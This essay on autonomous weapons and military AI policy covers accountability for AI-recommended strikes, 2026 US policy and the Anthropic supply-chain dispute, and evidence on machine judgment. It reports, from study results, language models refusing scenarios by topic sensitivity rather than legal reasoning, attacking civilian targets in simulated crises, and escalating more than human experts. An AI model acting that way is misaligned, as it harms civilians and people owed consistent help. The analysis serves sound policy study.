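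Finally, reviewers have to be free to refuse. The Cove ends by reminding officers that they can say no, but that may be hard if their superiors measure success by the number of targets struck. Commanders could test this in exercises by adding some bad targets to the list, such as a clinic that an old map marks as a barracks. If reviewers approve most of them, there is little reason to trust their approvals in war.

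### Who answers for a bad recommendation?

Software cannot stand trial or pay compensation, so people and states have to answer for strikes on the targets it recommends. The fairest way to divide responsibility for a strike is by what each party could have done to prevent it.

| Party | What it controls | When it should answer | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | The checks they make and the doubts they report | When they skip a check they had time to make | They may see only the software's summary |
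| Commander | The final approval, the pace of work and the checks required | When they approve a strike without a reasonable basis or set a pace that prevents checking | They may be unable to audit the recommendation |
| Developer | The training data, tests, displays and warnings | When it hides or ignores a known fault | It may not know how the military uses its product |
| State | The whole system, including any inquiry | When its forces break the law of war | It usually investigates itself |

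The Cove holds the commander mainly responsible, even for a recommendation they cannot fully audit. This prevents commanders from using the software as an excuse, since "the computer recommended it" is no better a defence than "an analyst told me". But it can be unfair to a junior commander who had 90 seconds to decide and no other source of information. The law already makes some allowance for honest and reasonable mistakes. The senior officers who set the pace, bought the software or failed to require a recent image usually had weeks or months to think, so they deserve less leniency.

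A developer's responsibility depends partly on what it knew. If Palantir had known that Maven displayed old entries as if they were new and had not warned its users, it would share the blame for any resulting strike. There is no public evidence that this happened. If the company had given a clear warning and officers had ignored it, the officers would be mainly at fault.

Under international law, a country is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty. This matters most for software like Maven, because a wrongful strike may result from small, forgivable errors by three people who never spoke to one another, such as an old database entry, an unclear display and a hurried approval.

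Investigators can assign responsibility only if someone keeps the right records. The Cove proposes that after every strike that AI recommended, units record the model, its confidence score and the evidence used to verify the target. Adding the age of the intelligence, the name of the person who approved the strike and the time they spent on it would let investigators distinguish a bad recommendation from a careless approval. If the military has such records for Minab, they could show whether Maven recommended the school as a target and when anyone last looked at a picture of it.

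## How are the rules being rewritten for AI?

As of early December 2026, US officials have changed a good deal of the policy surrounding autonomous weapons, but apparently not the central text, Directive 3000.09. President Trump ordered the directive updated by 3 September, but the Department of Defense does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 version is the latest known. The department has decided that its AI suppliers may not forbid any lawful use of their products, and it has begun to set up a command for autonomous warfare. A Senate committee has approved a stricter standard for human involvement, but it has apparently not become law.

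### Did the January memo remove the judgment standard?

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo to the department's senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wants an "AI-first" fighting force and started seven projects to show how fast the department can move. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology developers to work on new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

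Human Rights Watch, in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, wrote that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The memo's text does not support this claim, since it mentions neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09, and a directive stays in force until officials change or cancel it. Five months later Trump ordered an update of the directive, which would make little sense if Hegseth had already removed its core requirement.

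Still, the group had reason to worry. The "Responsible AI" section of Hegseth's memo dealt only with removing ideological "tuning" from models and ending suppliers' limits on lawful military use. The department's 2020 principles had used "responsible" to mean that people exercise judgment and care. Hegseth also ordered the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, which could affect those principles.

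The memo also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and can waive "non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is a non-statutory requirement. Suppose testers want two more months to try a loitering munition against decoys, and its developers complain to the board. The directive lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review but not the testing, but the memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A lawyer could argue that the directive's specific rules on weapons outrank a general memo about AI, but Hegseth didn't settle which prevails.

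He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. That is reasonable for a model that drafts emails, but it may not leave enough time for realistic tests of a model that helps to choose targets. Commanders are also under pressure to use AI, because exercises that make no meaningful use of it face a funding review.

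### Anthropic's two limits

Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The requirement led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial large language model cleared for classified networks (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

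Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth ordered officials to label the company a "supply chain risk". Human Rights Watch reports that the department quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted the "any lawful use" term. Hegseth made the formal finding on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

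The Pentagon's main argument, made by its chief technology officer, was that it is not democratic for a company to limit the military's use of Claude. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither the public nor soldiers choose a company's executives. A more practical argument is that a phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare" might or might not cover a ship's gun in automatic mode, and a crew with five seconds to respond can't ask the supplier what it meant. Freedberg reports that Anthropic had questioned the reported use of Claude in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran, which gave officials a reason to fear that it would object during a war.

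However, suppliers normally choose what they sell and on what terms, and the department was free to buy from someone else. A developer may also know its model's weaknesses better than its customers do. A language model can be very useful to an analyst who checks its work but unfit to select targets alone.

"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it may sound, because US law does not ban fully autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite the directive's judgment standard, which is a policy. Anthropic's contract was one of the few limits that the department couldn't change by itself. Someone who thinks elected officials should set such limits can still see a problem if those officials have not put any firm limit into law.

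Even if the Pentagon's principle is right, the penalty may still have been unfair, because refusing to buy Claude would have been milder than labelling its maker a risk. The timing also complicates the case for urgency, since the label came days after the start of the Iran war, in which American forces reportedly used Claude. But replacing software during a war takes time, so the department could reasonably consider a product risky and still need several months to remove it.

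### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two parallel lawsuits. A federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction in March, but the Pentagon said its ban still stood. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a national security risk that the law covers.

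Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

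Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. The petition was apparently still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and the September ruling stands unless the court changes it.

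These cases concern the government's power over its suppliers. The September ruling did not decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons or how much human judgment such weapons need.

### What Trump ordered in June

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Freedberg that the memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute and that there was "no other interpretation". Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who defended the 2023 directive, agreed that its passages on companies reflect the dispute. But *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which Horowitz wrote with Nguyen, finds more continuity than change in the policy as a whole and says officials already expected an update of the directive.

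The White House requires the new directive to ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately, to respect the chain of command, and to remain consistent with the rest of the memorandum, including its demand that AI be "controllable". Trump accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He does not say how much oversight American weapons need, and the phrase "human judgment" does not appear.

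The emphasis on the chain of command determines who is responsible for a weapon, but not when that person has to make a decision. If an autonomous boat sank a ferry it had mistaken for a minelayer, investigators could trace responsibility from the crew that launched the boat to the admiral who approved the mission. They could do this even if nobody had looked at an image of the ferry before the attack.

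The demand for controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system, could fill this gap, depending on what the department counts as the "system". If it is the boat on its mission, someone has to be able to recall the boat before it fires. If it is the software in 50 such boats, the department might claim to meet the requirement by grounding the fleet after the ferry sinks, which would protect only later ferries. The updated directive could settle this in a sentence by requiring that an operator be able to act during the attack, or by listing the weapons exempt from that requirement.

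The deadlines were also in an awkward order. Trump wanted the new directive within 90 days but gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Meeting the first deadline would have meant revising the weapons rule a month before the test methods were due.

The directive will now need a review every year. More than ten years passed between the first two versions, which is too long for a technology that changes this quickly. But a weapon can take several years to develop, and its designers need to know which standard it must meet. Yearly reviews also give each set of officials a regular chance to loosen the rules. A sensible compromise would be to update the technical requirements often and the standard of human judgment rarely.

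### Who can switch the software off?

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, describes this as a demand for "no 'kill switches'".

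This rule makes sense for the military, because if a supplier could shut down targeting software from its own offices, a hacker or a disgruntled employee might be able to do the same. But the rule also makes the department responsible for acting quickly on faults. Suppose a developer discovers that its model mistakes some ambulances for military trucks. The developer can warn the department and offer a corrected version, but it can't install the correction or turn off the model itself. If officials take a week to approve the change, forces may use the faulty model in the meantime.

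Developers train many models to refuse certain requests, and the memorandum does not specify whether a refusal in a particular case would "prevent use" of the system. If it would, suppliers may have to provide the military with versions that lack those refusals, as Hegseth's January memo already implies.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Freedberg links this provision to the National Security Agency, which uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The exception lets the government keep a supplier it has called a risk, which is practical but makes the threat of termination less convincing.

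Nguyen thinks the memorandum gives the government control of a deployed system. The memorandum leaves open whether a laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on the system's use. He believes Congress should set them.

### The repealed nuclear safeguard

NSPM-11 also repealed National Security Memorandum-25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The repeal appears to cover this framework, and NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

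The repeal did not authorise anyone to give AI control of a nuclear weapon. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made almost the same commitment, and under section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, US policy still calls for positive human action in carrying out the president's decision. But the repeal removed a government-wide prohibition, and the remaining protections are not equally strong.

The difference matters most for the advice a president receives. Suppose software analyses radar and satellite data and reports a missile attack straight to the president, without an officer checking it. People would still decide whether to retaliate and would carry out any order, so the system might not conflict with the principle of positive human action. But it would conflict with the posture review, which also covers actions that inform the decision. A president can replace that review without Congress.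 Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, which might contain a new nuclear safeguard, but outsiders cannot check.

### Has the department issued the update?

The department may have missed the September deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it. It published the two earlier versions, so a secret replacement would break with its practice. Some members of Congress may know more than the public, because the secretary has to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

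The 2023 directive stays in force if its replacement misses the deadline, and NSPM-11 sets no penalty for delay. Weapons developers still have to meet the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" unless officials have replaced it out of public view.

Critics and supporters of the update have been arguing about a text they haven't seen. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how the new directive would protect Americans from autonomous weapons, and asserted that it would increase the risk to civilians, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Horowitz thought a revision could be useful if it made the directive easier for the public to understand, but said everything depended on its substance. Gallego could be right, especially if the department applies the January memo's approach to testing. But the order itself doesn't require a weaker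 standard, and the demand for controllability could support a stronger one.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he had already ordered a new manager for unmanned systems. The team planning the command is called Project Agincourt, after the English victory of 1415, in which archers with cheap longbows beat a larger, armoured French army. The project's chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader.

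*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the schedule that West and his deputy issued on 30 November.

| Date | What the department plans to do |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the powers the command needs |
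| 7 January 2027 | Send the president its choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Have the command ready for its first operations |

A new unified combatant command needs authority from Congress, according to Vincent. Under West's schedule, Hegseth would delegate powers he already has if Congress passes no legislation. That might be enough to bring drone programmes together, but it could not give the command powers that only Congress can grant.

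The schedule does not cover who will supervise the weapons. Under the 2023 directive, each service certifies that its operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. Hegseth wants "service-like authorities" for the new command, which may include training its own operators. If so, the updated directive should specify whether the command or the services certify them. Otherwise the Army and the command might each assume that the other had checked a drone crew's training.

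A specialised command could improve supervision. Soldiers who spend their careers with autonomous systems would have more time than Patriot crews had to learn how their machines fail, and a single headquarters could spread the lessons of an accident faster than separate programmes could.

But the command's leaders may also have an incentive to spend less on human control. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective" unmanned forces while "winning the cost exchange", that is, making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Secure data links and well-trained operators add to the price of a cheap drone, as a data link would have done for LOCAAS. This makes the senior review more important, because the officials who approve an autonomous weapon should not be the ones whose success depends on fielding it quickly.

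### What Congress has required so far

The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of waivers of the directive. This would help lawmakers notice if "urgent military need" became a routine excuse for skipping the senior review, though it would not stop a waiver. It is also unclear whether the requirement would apply if Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board lifted a testing requirement under its own powers.

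Several members of Congress proposed firmer rules in 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would apply to "high-consequence decisions", including support for lethal targeting and the use of autonomous weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). Each decision would need a designated person with documented authority and the practical ability to override or shut down the system. The requirement for practical ability is important because a Patriot operator who had one minute and a misleading screen might not meet it, even if formally able to override the system.

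When the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft defence act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June, it mainly followed a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but also included substantial portions of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text, so the standard had support from both parties at that stage.

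### "Ultimate human responsibility"

The committee's draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The addition is less strict than it sounds, because a commander can be responsible for a drone that nobody can stop.

The committee's detailed requirements would come much closer to human control than the 2023 directive does. Systems would have to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or end an operation, have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. Read literally, these requirements would rule out a radar-hunting drone that loses all contact with its crew after launch, although such a drone could satisfy the directive. A developer might reply that a timer that destroys the drone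 after 30 minutes is a way to end its operation, so Congress would need to specify whether a person must be able to end the operation.

The military would also have to keep records of the "data and logic" each system uses to select targets. For a rule-based weapon like Aegis, the record could list the conditions an aircraft met. Recording the logic of a trained model is harder because it has no readable list of conditions. A useful record would include the image the model examined, so that investigators could run it through the same version of the software and find out whether the model or the person made the mistake.

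According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. This could extend the standard to targeting software such as Maven. But the draft does not define how much judgment is appropriate, so a planner who approved a long list of targets in a few minutes might still claim to have met the standard.

The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they expose a fault before anyone dies. Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft in a test three years before it killed allied airmen, and that warning might have been harder to overlook if every programme had been required to consult such a record. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to verify that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget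 request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough staff to do so.

The draft would categorically prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is firmer than section 1638, which only states a policy. The draft would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Gillibrand's bill would restrict. A president could therefore personally decide to launch while relying on a target list that AI had produced.

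### What happened to the defence bill

The Senate committee's text became caught in disputes that had little to do with autonomous weapons. In mid-July Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the bill because of the Iran war, although two Democratic senators had written the model for its AI section. On 22 July the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that House leaders arranged to attach the defence bill to the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act.

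The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November. *Defense, 2027*, a Senate Appropriations Committee summary, still cited it by its Senate number, S. 4784, as is usual for a pending bill. If Congress does not finish it before the current session ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again. Negotiators could also remove or weaken the section on autonomous weapons before a final vote.

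### Proposals for a clearer standard

Tan, who analysed the directive's definitions for Just Security, thinks the department should clarify them but need not replace them. The first change would be to explain how narrow a "specific target group" must be. This would matter in Tan's example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives.

The competing texts would handle that swarm in different ways.

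| Text | What it would require | What it would mean for the scattered tanks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Appropriate human judgment, and limits on time and area | Unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one without counting as autonomous |
| NSPM-11 | AI that people can monitor and correct | Someone may need to be able to recall the swarm, depending on what "system" means |
| Senate committee's draft | Supervision, a way to intervene, and records of target selection | An operator could stop the swarm, and investigators could check its choices |
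| Gillibrand's bill | A designated person with a practical ability to override | That person would need enough time and information to notice that the formation had broken up |
| Tan's proposal | A clearer definition of a target group | The commander would know in advance whether the approval still applied |

Tan's first proposal would be the easiest to adopt, and it would help most with weapons near the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous. For example, the department could rule that approval to attack a formation ends when its vehicles scatter, unless an operator selects them again. But if a swarm had lost its data link, an enemy could then defeat it by driving in different directions. Commanders who did not want to accept that risk could seek approval for the swarm as an autonomous weapon through the senior review meant for such weapons.

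Even with a better definition of which weapons to review, officials would still need a standard for how much judgment is enough. Tan considers the right level a matter of weighing risks, based on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. That list is sound for a designer, but it gives an operator no minimum to rely on. The Senate and Gillibrand texts are more useful here because they specify what the operator must be able to do.

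Tan's second proposal concerns the use of AI agents to help plan attacks and carry out several of their steps, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". Tan points out that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon, and wants the directive to specify where such systems belong. Bondar and Mande made a similar argument at CSIS, but their definition is broader and could cover software far from any strike. Tan avoids that problem by leaving the department to define the new category, but this postpones the hardest part of the work.

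Nguyen proposes that Congress write the revised directive into law once the department issues it. This would stop a later secretary from weakening the standard without Congress. But it would also let the department draft the rule that is supposed to bind it, and lawmakers can't yet know whether the revised text will deserve that protection. They could avoid this problem by writing the operator's minimum powers, such as the ability to stop an attack in progress, into law and leaving the technical details to the yearly review.

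## Would a machine without fear or fatigue judge better?

Machines already beat people at some narrow tasks, such as reacting to a fast missile, but there is no good public evidence that they can tell civilians from fighters in a crowded street as well as a soldier can.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for such machines in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) and *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). His argument has four premises:

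1. Soldiers under stress make mistakes and commit abuses, even when they are well trained.
2. A machine need not feel fear, get tired or want revenge.
3. In some settings, machines will eventually identify targets and follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do.
4. Where a machine would do less wrong than a soldier, using it is permitted and may even be required.

Arkin bases his last premise on a claim by Human Rights Watch, one of his opponents, that there is a moral imperative to use precision-guided weapons in cities. He thinks the same imperative could apply to using a robot that harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

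Arkin claims less than people often assume. He expected robots to outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations and alongside human troops. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he wrote that battlefield use of such "ethical" software was probably a decade or two away.

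His laboratory built a prototype called an ethical governor and tested it in simulation. The software checks each proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It also requires an order from a human commander that covers the attack. A prohibition may block an attack on a tank beside a hospital, and even in an empty field the robot won't fire on a tank unless a commander has ordered attacks on tanks. But these checks depend on the robot identifying objects correctly. If the robot misidentifies an ambulance on camera as an army truck, the software won't apply the rule that protects ambulances.

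### The American case for smarter weapons

The US paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), written for the UN talks in Geneva, lists five ways autonomous technology could protect civilians. Weapons could disarm or destroy themselves when no longer needed. Software could help commanders notice civilians and predict the damage from an attack. Automatic targeting could make weapons more accurate, and other equipment could give troops more time before they have to shoot in self-defence.

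Most of these benefits don't require a machine to decide whom to attack. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties over seven years against the Thanh Hoa bridge before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The new bombs were far more accurate, but people still chose the target. Similarly, a system of microphones and computers can locate the source of gunfire in less than a second. It could stop a frightened platoon from shooting at the wrong house while leaving the decision to fire to the platoon.

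Arkin argues that a robot can wait when it is unsure, because it has no life to protect. A remotely controlled robot can also wait, since its operator is somewhere safer. But the operator's safety doesn't guarantee good judgment. Arkin points to abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones, whose operators may be thousands of miles from the fighting.

### How bad is the human record?

Arkin is right that soldiers make serious mistakes. According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation, misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

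Some of Arkin's other evidence is weaker. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's doubtful claim that few riflemen fired in battle, which would not show that soldiers harm civilians even if it were true. He also relies on the Army's 2006 survey in Iraq to conclude that it is "unrealistic" to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in battle. The survey's results were disturbing, but they don't justify that conclusion, because most of those surveyed reported no mistreatment and good leadership seems to make it rarer. A machine should therefore have to do better than a well-led soldier with good information, since armies can also improve leadership and information.

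### Fearless machines fail in other ways

A machine can be built without anger or a need for sleep, but how cautious it is depends on the people who build and use it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which ten drones used AI to identify their targets and killed at least two soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, referring to the area the user selects. These drones had no fear, but they were not the careful robots that Arkin had in mind. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

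Machines can also be brittle, meaning they work well in familiar conditions but fail in new ones, as Maven did at first in Ukraine. A soldier who moves from a desert to a snowy field also makes more mistakes at first, but still knows what a truck is.

An enemy can cause such failures deliberately. *ARMOR* (2026) tests a defence against printed patches that hide cars from the software in aerial cameras. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a method for designing clothes that hide their wearers from drone software. Earlier clothing patterns became less effective as a drone changed its height or angle, and they were easy for people to see. Someone watching the drone's video might therefore notice a pattern that fooled the software. Ordinary camouflage and decoys also fool people, so a person and the software may each catch some of the other's mistakes.

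A third danger is that a whole fleet can repeat one error. Suppose 100 soldiers at different checkpoints each see one water truck with a long pipe on top, and each has a 1 percent chance of mistaking it for a rocket launcher. On average, they will attack one truck. Suppose instead that 100 drones all run the same model, which has a 1 percent chance of having learned this mistake. The average is still one truck, but there is a 1 percent chance that the drones attack all 100, and otherwise they attack none. An enemy who discovered the flaw could also exploit it.

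Soldiers' errors can also spread, as they did on Makin Island. But a drone fleet has one advantage, because developers can correct every drone with a single update once they know about the fault. The danger is greatest in the first hours, before anyone has noticed the fault.

### What have tests measured?

Public tests of target recognition only loosely resemble war. Military images are scarce, so *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested models developed for civilian use on a new set of images of military vehicles, some small in the picture or partly hidden. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used 303 web images of seven types of camouflaged vehicle. Most were close-ups taken from the ground in which the vehicle was easy to see, so the main task was to tell similar types apart. A drone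 over a battlefield would first have to find the vehicle, perhaps through smoke and from a kilometre away.

Vehicles are also easier to recognise than civilians. A T-90 tank has a fixed shape, whereas a civilian may differ from a fighter only in what they are doing. Arkin listed telling civilians from fighters among the "daunting" problems, along with recognising people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

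The US Air Force produced better evidence for Arkin's view in DASH-3, an experiment held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Military personnel and AI tools each planned responses to problems such as an airstrike or a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the human plans. People took about 19 minutes to plan, and the AI tools took less than one.

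This is close to the comparison Arkin wanted, because the organisers put the human planners under stress. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The problems lay outside the participants' normal training, and many forgot or misremembered parts of a 20-page briefing. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could use it. The headline figure also compares the best of several tools with people in general. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an earlier round software was about as accurate as people, and that only 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid because of a fault that a single adjustment would have fixed.

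DASH-3 measured whether plans would work, given constraints such as fuel, timing and routes. Its results show that a machine can remember a briefing better than a stressed officer can, but not that it can recognise a farmer.

Legal judgment has had a separate test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine language models 136 written scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. They scored each model's tactical decisions from 0 to 1 and measured how often its recommendations complied with the law of war. These are the results for three of the models:

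| Model | Tactical score, open ground or desert | Tactical score, cities | Legal compliance, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a small model | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31% |

All nine models did worse in cities than in the open. The small models matter because a drone that loses its data link can run only a model that fits on the computer it carries. Engineers often compress a model to make it fit, by storing its numbers less precisely. Heavy compression cut the small Llama model's legal compliance from 31 percent to 7.5 percent.

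Claude's average score also fell sharply, from 0.84 to 0.48, when the researchers replaced 40 percent of the tactical information with contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. Models tended to choose one version of events and ignore the other. Though they had no fear, they made a mistake similar to the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the Vincennes' crew. Arkin had argued that robots need not suffer from this problem.

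The study also found that writing out their reasoning before answering, which five models could do, raised those models' legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues tested the models in January and February 2026, so newer ones may score higher. They did not give soldiers the same scenarios, so the results don't show whether 92 percent is better or worse than a tired lieutenant would score. Other language models scored the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers. On a sample of 27 scenarios, model judges using the checklists agreed with human experts about 89 percent of the time on average.

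Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, with language models playing the governments of invented countries. Llama-3.1 attacked a civilian target at least once in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. All three models are now old, and Drinkall's fixed list of actions included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps, which a real planning tool could leave out. The large differences between models still matter, because a military that chooses a model is also choosing how much risk to civilians it accepts.

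A few studies have compared models with people directly. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites one from 2024 in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models don't tire, but they may still be inconsistent. According to research cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a model may change its decision if someone rewords the question or asks it again.

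These results support Arkin's third premise for planning and, in part, for finding military equipment, but not yet for deciding which people in a city are lawful targets.

### Mercy, refusal and reading intent

*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the view of many critics that machines lack something only people can bring to war. That view includes the claim that machines can never follow the law because they lack human understanding and compassion.

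If machines replace soldiers, the loss of mercy matters. A soldier may spare an enemy he could lawfully shoot because the man is half-dressed and running away. Someone could program a machine not to shoot in that case, but they would have to think of it beforehand. However, the feelings behind such mercy can also lead soldiers to take revenge on a village, so an army can't assume that emotion reduces civilian deaths on balance.

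The argument about unlawful orders is stronger. A commander who wants a massacre needs many soldiers to take part, and some may refuse or report it. With a fleet of robots, the commander might need only a few people who can change the software. Arkin would reply that his ethical governor can refuse too, and that it can't be threatened or shamed into obeying, but he concedes that a military may be reluctant to give robots a right to refuse orders. He also suggests robots could watch for abuses and report them, which might help because many soldiers in the Iraq survey would not report their comrades. However, an unarmed camera could do the reporting.

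Current models also refuse for the wrong reasons. In WARBENCH, the three commercial models refused all scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, although the scenarios were similarly violent. Li and colleagues concluded that the refusals depended more on how sensitive the topic was than on legal judgment.

People sometimes refuse to believe a machine, which can be just as valuable. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. But Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, warns against relying on this example and points to an incident involving false intelligence from AI during the war with Iran. Petrov's case shows that a person with doubts and a little time can catch a machine's error, but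 we can't infer from it how often people will.

Reading intent is the hardest task for both soldiers and machines. Someone crouching by a road may be planting a bomb or tying a shoe, and a soldier can use tone of voice, local habits and what happened a minute ago to work out which. This is a human strength, but people also judged the intent of the girls with the sickles.

### Does doing less wrong settle the matter?

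Arkin's fourth premise is reasonable for a single strike. If a robot and a soldier would attack the same target, and the robot would harm fewer civilians, it is hard to explain to those civilians why the soldier should carry out the attack. But a safer weapon can lead a military to attack more often. If robots halved the share of strikes that were wrongful, but commanders ordered three times as many strikes because no soldiers' lives were at risk, the number of wrongful strikes would rise by half.

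*Crimes of Dispassion* makes the related objection that substituting machines for people encourages systematic killing and leads to more violence. Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), would ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future, rather than whether weapons can comply with the law. Nobody can measure that in advance, but the possibility is a good reason to judge these weapons by the total harm they do.

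Others object to machines killing people at all, however accurately they do it. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow finds the case that killer robots are evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to justify a ban. His argument will probably not persuade someone who thinks the main duty is to save civilian lives.

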